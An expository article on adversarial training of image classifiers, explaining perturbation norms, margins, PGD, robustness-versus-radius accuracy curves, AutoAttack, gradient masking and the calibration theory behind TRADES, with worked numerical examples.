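# Adversarial training objectives compared across perturbation sizes

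## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way of training an image classifier to label images correctly even when someone has deliberately altered them slightly. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters until the network labels a large set of example images correctly. Adversarial training does the same, but an attack algorithm first alters the images, within a set limit, in whatever way most increases the network's error. A network that withstands small alterations can still fail under larger ones, and the version of the method that works best at one limit may not work best at another.

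### From pixels to a decision

A classifier for $K$ classes takes an image $x$, which is a list of pixel values, and computes one score per class. These scores $f^1(x), \dots, f^K(x)$ are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp f^i(x)}{\sum_j \exp f^j(x)}.$$

The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the true class. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a ship. Training lowers the average cross-entropy over the training images, and one can then read the softmax outputs as the network's estimated class probabilities.

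The decision boundary of a class is the set of images for which that class's logit equals the largest of the other logits. Cross-entropy on unaltered images has no term for an image's distance from that boundary.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of a real image that a person would label as before but the network labels wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They succeeded on every image and every network they tried, usually with changes too faint to notice. For example, they made AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, label altered copies of a random selection of pictures "ostrich".

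Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues brought accuracy to zero with perturbations whose standard deviation was about 0.06 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. So the direction of the change matters much more than its size. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a recent theoretical paper, starts from the same observation that a network can classify two images differently even when they look identical to the eye.

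### Perturbation sizes and what they mean for a pixel

"Slightly altered" needs a unit. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixel values. Two ways of measuring it are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value, so a limit of $\varepsilon$ on this norm lets an attacker change every pixel value at once, each by at most $\varepsilon$. The l2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length. A limit on this norm applies to all the changes combined, so the attacker can make small changes to many pixels or larger changes to a few.

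Most of the experiments use two datasets. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images, 10,000 of them for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as cat, ship or truck. MNIST (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*) has 60,000 training and 10,000 test greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.

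A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (red, green and blue for each pixel), each an integer from 0 to 255. The usual limit of 8/255 in the l-infinity norm lets each value shift by up to 8, about 3% of the full range, so 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. On MNIST the usual limit is much larger, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 of 255 brightness levels, so a black background pixel may turn dark grey. MNIST digits are close to binary, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier that only has to tell ink from no ink should cope with changes of this order, as people do.

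Perturbation sizes in the l-infinity and l2 norms are not interchangeable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by exactly 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.74. An l2 limit of 1.74 would also allow an attacker to change a single value from 0 to 1, which has an l2 length of 1 but exceeds the l-infinity limit of 8/255.

### The margin

The margin of an image is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier get it wrong. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define it through the logit margin loss, the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit:

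$$L^{\mathrm{LM}}(x,y) = \max_{j \neq y} f^j(x) - f^y(x).$$

The value is negative when the classifier is right, zero on the decision boundary and positive when the classifier is wrong. The margin is then

$$d(x,y) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L^{\mathrm{LM}}(x+\delta, y) \ge 0,$$

and an image that the network already misclassifies has margin zero, because no change is necessary.

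For a linear classifier, we can compute the l-infinity margin by hand. Take a two-pixel image $x = (0.8, 0.2)$ whose true class is A, and let the logits be $f^A = 3x_1$ and $f^B = 4x_2 + 0.9$. Then $f^A = 2.4$ and $f^B = 1.7$, so the logit margin loss is $-0.7$ and the classifier is correct. The best attack limited to $\varepsilon$ per pixel darkens the first pixel by $\varepsilon$ and brightens the second by $\varepsilon$. This lowers $f^A$ by $3\varepsilon$ and raises $f^B$ by $4\varepsilon$, so the lead of 0.7 shrinks by $7\varepsilon$. The lead reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where the image is $(0.7, 0.3)$ and both logits equal 2.1, so the l-infinity margin is 0.1.

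In the l2 norm, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it. Along this path the lead shrinks by $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ per unit of distance, so the margin is $0.7/5 = 0.14$. In general, the margin of a two-class linear classifier is its lead in logits divided by a norm of $w$, the difference between the two classes' weights. For l-infinity perturbations the norm is $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w$, and for l2 perturbations it is the Euclidean length $\|w\|_2$.

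The division by $\|w\|_1$ is central to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, which is that many tiny changes add up when each one reduces the lead. If the weights separating two classes all had size 0.01 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the worst perturbation of size 8/255 would reduce the lead by 0.96. With random signs, the same changes would mostly cancel and typically shift the lead by less than 0.02.

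The margin and the logit margin loss measure different things. Multiplying both logits in the example by ten changes the logit margin loss from $-0.7$ to $-7$ and the cross-entropy from 0.40 to 0.001, but it does not move the boundary, so the margin is still 0.1. A network can therefore reach a very low training loss while every image is very close to the boundary. For a deep network, no formula gives the margin, and a successful attack shows only that the margin is no larger than the perturbation it used.

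### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the limit on the attacker directly into the training objective. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters, $L$ for the cross-entropy and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of labelled images, fixed-radius training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

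The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for the current network. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no perturbation within $\varepsilon$ can change its predicted label.

In the two-pixel example, the inner maximum is $\log(1 + \exp(7\varepsilon - 0.7))$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, half the margin, this is 0.53, and multiplying the logits by ten lowers it to 0.03. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, twice the margin, it is 1.10, and the same multiplication raises it to 7.00. Scaling up the logits lowers the loss only for images whose margin already exceeds $\varepsilon$, so for the others the decision boundary has to move.

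Goodfellow and colleagues tested on MNIST whether training on random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations, up to 0.25 per pixel, could replace the maximisation. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Networks trained on two kinds of noise did about as badly, misclassifying 86.2% and 90.4%, while training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

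### One step of the attack and one step of training

For a deep network the inner maximum has to be approximated, and the standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed.) It starts from a random point within the allowed set and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

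where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns any value that has strayed outside the limit to the nearest allowed one. Take a pixel value that was originally 120, under a limit of 8 and a step of 2, and suppose earlier steps have brought it to 127. If the gradient shows that a brighter pixel raises the loss, the step gives 129. The limit is 128, so the projection sets it to 128. The same happens to all 3,072 values at once, and values must also stay between 0 and 255. The l-infinity version uses only the sign of the gradient because each pixel has its own allowance, and an attacker gains nothing by leaving any of it unspent when the loss is close to linear.

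Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 PGD steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of full size $\varepsilon$ and requires much less computation, but accuracy under this attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network against the single-step attack at 8/255, it had 95.1% accuracy under that attack and 0.0% under seven-step PGD.

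PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum loss. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they granted that isolated, higher maxima could exist where such methods rarely reach. The conjecture is reasonable for their networks, but it is based on a handful of images and may not hold for networks trained with another objective.

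Each training step draws a small batch of images and runs PGD on each one with the parameters held fixed. It then computes the cross-entropy on the perturbed images, takes its gradient with respect to the parameters with the perturbations held fixed, and moves the parameters a small distance against that gradient. With seven attack steps, each update needs about eight forward-backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

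Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbations fixed when computing the parameter gradient, even though the worst perturbation changes with the parameters. Where the maximiser is unique and the loss is smooth, the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient of the loss at the maximiser. The theorem doesn't apply exactly to real networks, because common layers aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximiser. Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the adversarial loss still falls steadily during training.

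### Training radius, test radius and accuracy

In this literature, $\varepsilon$ denotes both the training radius and the test radius. The training radius limits the perturbations in the training objective. The test radius limits the attacker's perturbations when someone evaluates the finished network, and the evaluator can set it to any value.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at a test radius $\varepsilon$ is the share it still classifies correctly under attack at that radius. With a perfect attack, this would be the share of test images whose margin exceeds $\varepsilon$. For example, if five images have l-infinity margins of 0, 3, 6, 10 and 20, in units of 1/255, clean accuracy is 80%, and robust accuracy is 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) note in *Theoretically Principled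 Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that the two accuracies are equal at radius zero. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows.

Real attacks miss some adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 8/255 scored 50.0% against a seven-step PGD attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step one, both at that same radius. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% under the twenty-step attack. These figures are from 2017, but a large gain in robustness with some loss of clean accuracy recurs throughout. Researchers have since adopted AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, to make such numbers comparable.

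A network's robust accuracy depends on the perturbation size, so a single figure at 8/255 doesn't show how it performs at other sizes. Ding and colleagues trained a network at 8/255 and attacked it at several radii, counting an image as robust only if none of their PGD attacks succeeded. Accuracy was 85.1% on clean images, 67.7% at 4/255, 46.5% at 8/255, 26.6% at 12/255 and 12.3% at 16/255.

### Which loss, and at which perturbation

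Fixed-radius training minimises the cross-entropy of the true label at the worst perturbation PGD can find within one radius shared by all images. The TRADES objective of Zhang and colleagues changes the loss, combining a loss on the clean image with a penalty on how far the network's output moves within the radius. Ding and colleagues argue that any single radius is arbitrary, since one that is too small leaves the network fragile, one that is too large reduces accuracy, and images differ in how much perturbation they can tolerate. Their MMA training keeps the cross-entropy but perturbs each correctly classified image by its own estimated margin, up to a maximum.

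## Measuring robustness over a range of perturbation sizes

Under a perfect attack, robust accuracy is the share of images whose margin exceeds the test radius. As a function of the radius $r$, it is

$$A(r) = \Pr\big[d(x,y) > r\big],$$

and plotting $A(r)$ against $r$ gives the accuracy curve. Göpfert and Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed such curves as a replacement for "point-wise" measures, meaning results at one radius.

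### What the curve says about margins

The accuracy curve shows the whole distribution of margins. Its height at zero is the clean accuracy, and the drop between two radii is the share of images whose margins lie between them. For example, Ding and colleagues trained a network at 8/255 whose accuracy fell by 21 percentage points between 4/255 and 8/255, so about a fifth of the test images have margins in that range, as estimated with their attacks.

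Where the curve is steep, many images have nearly the same margin. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, saw the slope change near 0.1 for two networks trained at that l-infinity radius, one on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. They suggest this could be overfitting to the radius. Training may have moved the boundary only just past 0.1 for many images, and a test at exactly 0.1 would count all of those images as robust.

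The area under the curve also has a simple meaning. For a single image, the curve is 1 until $r$ reaches the margin and 0 afterwards, so the area from 0 to $R$ is the margin itself, or $R$ if the margin is larger. Averaging over images gives

$$\int_0^R A(r)\,dr = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^R \mathbf{1}\{d(x,y) > r\}\,dr\right] = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(d(x,y), R)\big].$$

In the earlier example, five images have margins of 0, 3, 6, 10 and 20, in units of 1/255. If $R$ is 16 in the same units, the capped margins are 0, 3, 6, 10 and 16, and their mean is 7. The area under the curve is also 7, because the curve is at 80% for the first 3 units, 60% for the next 3, 40% for the next 4 and 20% for the last 6, and 2.4 + 1.8 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 7. Dividing 7 by $R$ gives the average robust accuracy over all radii from 0 to 16/255, about 44%.

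### Curves that cross

Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which the most accurate classifier is the least robust. The input $x$ is a single number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This range is divided into intervals of equal length $w$, whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. The Bayes classifier, which always picks the more probable label, makes no errors on clean inputs. A constant classifier that labels every input positive is wrong on half of them.

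Away from the two ends of the line, the Bayes classifier's margin at $x$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearer end of the interval containing it. This distance is uniformly distributed between 0 and $w/2$, so the robust error at radius $r$ is $2r/w$ until $r = w/2$, where it reaches 1. The constant classifier's robust error is 1/2 at every radius, because no perturbation changes its prediction. The two errors are equal at $r = w/4$.

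If $w = 0.1$, for instance, the Bayes classifier has 40% robust error at $r = 0.02$ and 60% at $r = 0.03$, so it is better than the constant classifier, which has 50% error, at the smaller radius and worse at the larger one. Zhang and colleagues evaluate only at $r = w$, where the Bayes classifier has 100% error and the constant classifier still has 50%. Part of this result comes from the definition of robust error, which keeps the original label even after $x$ has moved into an interval where the other label is true.

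The accuracy curves of two classifiers can cross more than once. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two finite sets of radii with no radius in common, one can find a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every radius in the first set and the other is more robust at every radius in the second. Their construction places two thresholds far apart on a line, with no data between them and one class on each side. Both thresholds separate the classes perfectly, but each is close only to the points on its own side. One can therefore choose the distances on the two sides independently, and these distances determine the two accuracy curves.

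The same study found crossings among networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD in the l-infinity norm. The "provable bound" network was trained to minimise an upper limit on its worst-case loss. Maximum-margin regularisation predates MMA training and enlarges the regions in which the network is linear.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
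| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Maximum-margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Maximum-margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training is best at a radius of 1/255 and worst at 8/255. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers, so these results are weak evidence about which method is best today. They do show that the top-ranked method can fall to last place within the range of radii that researchers normally use. Risse and colleagues also looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them reported results for only one radius.

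In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 20 published robust networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They ranked the networks by robust accuracy at each of ten radii. Under l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks changed rank by at least five places over the range. Under l-infinity attacks on ImageNet, all ten changed rank by at least two places.

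Some of the reordering on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the mix of networks, most of which were not trained against l2 attacks. For l-infinity attacks, Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of networks whose curves cross beyond the standard test radius. Most of the l-infinity reordering must therefore happen at smaller radii, or where accuracies are so low that tiny differences decide the rank. So a ranking at the standard l-infinity radius may be a fair guide to how these networks rank under somewhat larger attacks, though the study gives no reason to expect this of networks trained with a different objective.

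### Averages over radii

Averaging over radii avoids relying on a single one, but still requires choosing which radii to include. In the alternating-interval example, the area under the Bayes classifier's curve up to $R$ is $R - R^2/w$ for $R \le w/2$, and the constant classifier's area is $R/2$. These are equal at $R = w/2$. For $R$ between $w/4$ and $w/2$, the Bayes classifier is better on average but worse at the largest radius. Beyond $w/2$, the constant classifier is better by both measures, and its lead in area grows with $R$ because it classifies half of the inputs correctly at every radius.

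Ding and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 contain a real case. They compared a network trained at a fixed 16/255 with one trained by MMA with $d_{\max}$ = 32/255, testing both at eight radii from 4/255 to 32/255. Here is how the comparison comes out under different averages, all computed from the same accuracies:

| Radii in the average | Fixed radius, 16/255 | MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
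| 4/255 to 16/255 | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| 4/255 to 32/255 | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| 0 and 4/255 to 32/255 | 28.3% | 29.4% |

The MMA network has the higher average accuracy over perturbation sizes up to 16/255, but the lower average when the range extends to 32/255. Including clean accuracy in that wider average puts the MMA network ahead again, because its clean accuracy is 84.4% and the other network's is 68.9%. Approximating the area under each curve with straight lines between the tested radii gives nearly equal mean capped margins of about 8.9/255 and 8.8/255.

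A weighted average of robust accuracies is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks a radius at random with those weights. Using equal weights from 4/255 to 32/255 means assuming that an attack at 32/255, where both networks have less than 2% accuracy, is as likely as one at 4/255. That assumption may suit someone who knows nothing about the attacker.

Scionis and colleagues rank networks by the area under their curves, divided by the area for a hypothetical network whose margin on each image is the largest of any network in the pool. This removes the need to choose a test radius, but the result depends on the pool, and two very different curves can have nearly the same area. For example, under l2 attacks at the standard radius of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity perturbations kept 71.1% accuracy, while another trained against three norms together kept 58.9%.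 Their curves cross at a larger radius, and the second network has the slightly better area score, 60.4% against 59.5%. Scionis and colleagues advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

### Why a measured curve is an upper bound

All of this assumes that the margins are known. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that checking whether any perturbation within a radius changes an image's label is computationally intractable in general. Researchers must rely on attacks instead, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one at every radius, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

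A weaker attack overestimates robustness by an amount that varies with the radius. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compares PGD with 10 and 100 steps on a set of pretrained image networks. The extra steps lowered the accuracy retained by a median of 6.8 percentage points at a radius of 0.25/255, 10.7 at 0.5/255 and 3.8 at 1/255. The gap is smallest at 1/255 because the weaker attack succeeds on nearly every image at that radius. These networks are far more fragile than adversarially trained ones, so the radii don't carry over to those, but a weak attack can distort the shape of a robustness curve as well as its height.

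Gradient masking causes much larger errors. The term describes a network on which gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace one cause to the gradient of the cross-entropy,

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x f^y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x f^i.$$

When the network gives the true class a probability near 1, $1-p_y$ and all the other $p_i$ are close to zero, and so is the gradient. In the two-pixel example of a linear classifier, the correct class's logit led by 0.7 and the margin was 0.1. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 leaves the margin at 0.1, but it raises the lead to 700 and lowers the wrong class's probability to about $10^{-304}$, which rounds to zero in the usual 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD never leaves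 its starting point.

Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy. At radius 0.031, a gradient attack on the cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 79.7%, but attacks that don't depend on the scale of the logits lowered it to about 41%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective.

The curve can reveal some attack failures. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so if measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed some adversarial examples. At 128/255 in the l-infinity norm, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image one label, so true robust accuracy on the ten equally frequent classes of CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 10% at this radius.

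A transfer attack gets around useless gradients by computing the perturbation on a different network and applying it to the target. This often works because networks trained on the same task tend to share adversarial examples. Ding and colleagues ran ten randomly started PGD attacks on each of 32 networks and tried all the resulting perturbations on every network, for a total of 320 attacks per image at each l-infinity radius on CIFAR-10. They also ran a gradient-free attack against their MMA networks on 100 test images, and it found no adversarial examples for the images on which PGD had failed. This result is some evidence against gradient masking, but 100 images is a small sample and a single gradient-free attack can also be weak.

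### AutoAttack and GAMA-PGD

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble, counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail.

The first component is APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the perturbation radius, and the attack checks its progress at preset points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. This guards against a badly chosen step size, a common reason PGD fails.

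A second run of the same algorithm replaces the cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. Write $f^{(1)} \ge f^{(2)} \ge f^{(3)}$ for the three largest logits. The loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{f^y - \max_{i\neq y} f^i}{f^{(1)} - f^{(3)}}.$$

For a cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship, the loss is $-1/2$, and it stays $-1/2$ if all the logits are multiplied by 1,000. The loss therefore resists masking that comes from the scale of the logits. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one wrong class at a time and tries the nine with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

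FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, without fixing a radius in advance. It approximates the boundary between the true class and a target class with a flat surface, moves towards it and repeats. It uses gradients of the logits, so it can succeed where the gradient of the loss has vanished.

Square needs no gradients and is mainly meant to catch gradient masking. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, checks the network's scores and keeps the change if it helps the attack, for up to 5,000 queries. On one CIFAR-10 network with 79.3% clean accuracy, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the better of the two APGD attacks reduced accuracy to 32.3%. Square reduced it to 20.4%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%, since some images resisted Square but not all of the other attacks.

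Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. For the MMA network, it gave 41.4% at 8/255, down from 47.2% under Ding and colleagues' 320 attacks. Those attacks were all PGD, and running one method many times evidently doesn't make up for a lack of variety. For TRADES, AutoAttack gave 53.1% at 0.031, down from a reported 56.4%.

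GAMA-PGD, from *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), is a single gradient attack with a different remedy for a difficult loss surface. With $p$ for the softmax outputs and $\tilde{x}$ for the perturbed image, it uses PGD to maximise

$$\max_{j\neq y} p_j(\tilde{x}) - p_y(\tilde{x}) + \lambda\,\|p(\tilde{x}) - p(x)\|_2^2.$$

The first two terms measure how close the image is to being misclassified. The last term increases as the output moves away from its value on the clean image, which smooths the loss surface and gives the search a direction early on. The weight $\lambda$ falls linearly to zero over the steps, so by the end the attack is maximising only the first two terms. The attack still relies on gradients, so a gradient-free attack such as Square is a useful check on its results.

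The robust accuracies AutoAttack reports are also upper bounds. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used an algorithm to choose which attacks to combine and how many steps to run each for. For 29 of 45 leading defences from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, their ensembles found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had before.

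The remaining error in the l-infinity norm may be small for ordinary adversarially trained networks. On 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues held out for testing, average accuracy under their largest ensemble of attacks was 0.2 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack at the standard l-infinity radii, but 1.5 points lower at the standard l2 radii. The ensemble's attacks all use gradients, however, so its agreement with AutoAttack cannot rule out gradient masking.

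## Calibrated surrogate losses and TRADES

Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of errors, because a tiny change to a network's parameters usually leaves the count unchanged. Training instead minimises a surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, chosen so that a low loss should mean few errors. Classification calibration is the standard condition for this to hold on unaltered inputs, and Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES from it.

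### Classification calibration

The theory is simplest for two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. The network then needs only one score $f(x)$, and it predicts the sign of that score. The product $y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and the surrogate loss is a function $\phi$ of this product. Two common choices are

$$\phi_{\text{hinge}}(\alpha) = \max(1-\alpha, 0), \qquad \phi_{\text{logistic}}(\alpha) = \log_2(1 + e^{-\alpha}).$$

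The logistic loss is the two-class cross-entropy in bits, with $f(x)$ as the difference between the two logits.

Some inputs are ambiguous and can occur with either label. Let $\eta$ be the probability that the label is $+1$ at a given input. If the network gives this input the score $\alpha$, its expected loss there is

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha).$$

Write $H(\eta)$ for the lowest expected loss over all scores, and $H^-(\eta)$ for the lowest over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign, meaning the sign of the less probable class. The loss is classification-calibrated if

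$$H^-(\eta) > H(\eta) \quad \text{for every } \eta \neq \tfrac12.$$

So whenever one class is more probable than the other, a score with the wrong sign must cost strictly more than the best score.

When $\eta = 0.8$, the expected hinge loss is $1 - 0.6\alpha$ for scores between $-1$ and 1, with a minimum of 0.4 at $\alpha = 1$. The best non-positive score is 0, with a loss of 1. With the logistic loss, the best score is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, with a loss of 0.72, and the best non-positive score is again 0, with a loss of 1. Both losses meet the condition. The loss $\max(-\alpha, 0)$ does not, because a score of zero gives zero loss whatever $\eta$ is, so minimising this loss need not identify the more probable class. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006) that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a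 negative slope there.

Classification calibration requires only that the score with the lowest expected loss have the right sign. It doesn't require accurate confidence scores, which would mean, for instance, that a network is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% probability. The expected hinge loss is lowest at a score of 1 for both $\eta = 0.55$ and $\eta = 0.99$, so the score has the right sign but doesn't show how probable the class is. The best logistic score is $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$, from which one can recover $\eta$, but classification calibration doesn't require this. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which lowers a network's confidence on perturbed images, uses "calibrated" to refer to accurate confidence scores.

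Calibration also leads to a numerical guarantee. Let $\psi(\theta)$ be the largest convex function that never exceeds $H^-(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}) - H(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2})$, the extra cost of a wrong sign when the two class probabilities differ by $\theta$. For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta) = \theta$. For the logistic loss,

$$\psi(\theta) = \tfrac12(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta) + \tfrac12(1+\theta)\log_2(1+\theta),$$

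which is about $0.72\,\theta^2$ when $\theta$ is small. Write $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ for the average surrogate loss on unaltered inputs, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)$ for the natural error, which is the share of unaltered inputs that $f$ misclassifies, and a star for the lowest value any function can reach. Bartlett and his co-authors showed that

$$\psi\big(\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}\big) \le \mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi.$$

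If the average hinge loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the natural error is within 1 percentage point of its own minimum. For the logistic loss, the same gap of 0.01 means the natural error is within about 12 points of its minimum.

### Natural error and boundary error

The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)$ at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs for which some perturbation within $\varepsilon$ leads to a wrong prediction. Each of these inputs is either wrong before any perturbation or right at first and wrong after one. The first group makes up the natural error. An input in the second group must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, since its score changes sign or reaches zero somewhere within that distance. Zhang and colleagues call the share of such inputs the boundary error, so that

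$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

In the earlier example of five images with margins of 0, 3, 6, 10 and 20, in units of 1/255, the natural error is 20%. At a radius of 8/255, the images with margins of 3 and 6 add a boundary error of 40%, for a robust error of 60%.

The decomposition is useful because its two parts require different information. Checking the natural error requires labels, but one can check whether an input $x$ lies near the boundary without a label, by comparing the network's output at $x$ with its output at nearby points.

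### The bound behind TRADES

Both parts of the robust error are counts, so Zhang and colleagues bound each with a surrogate. Their Theorem 3.1 is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

It holds for every data distribution, every score function $f$ and every $\lambda > 0$, as long as $\phi$ is classification-calibrated and non-negative, with $\phi(0) \ge 1$.

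The left side is the gap between the network's robust error and the lowest natural error any classifier could have. The first term on the right bounds the excess natural error, using the inequality for $\psi$. The last term bounds the boundary error. If a perturbation changes the sign of the score, the product $f(x')f(x)$ is negative and the usual losses are at least 1, so the term counts every such input at least once.

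The last term is also positive for many inputs whose prediction cannot change within the radius. Suppose the clean score is 2 and the lowest score within the radius is 0.1. The prediction is stable, but with the hinge loss and $\lambda = 1$, the product is 0.2 and the term is 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the argument of $\phi$ rises to 2 and the term falls to zero. A small $\lambda$ also has a drawback, because if the lowest score were $-0.1$, the same change in $\lambda$ would raise the term from 1.2 to 3.

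Zhang and colleagues describe the bound as tight in a worst-case sense. Their Theorem 3.2 states that, for losses that fall to zero for large scores and any value of the left side between 0 and 1, there is a distribution, a score function and a $\lambda$ for which the two sides agree almost exactly. No smaller bound of this form can therefore hold for all distributions and score functions. The bound may still be loose on a particular dataset.

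Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on MNIST, training a network with the hinge loss at a radius of 0.1 to tell the digit 1 from the digit 3. For four values of $\lambda$, the two sides of the bound differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they call very small. However, the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice that error. The task was also easy, with no natural errors under ordinary training.

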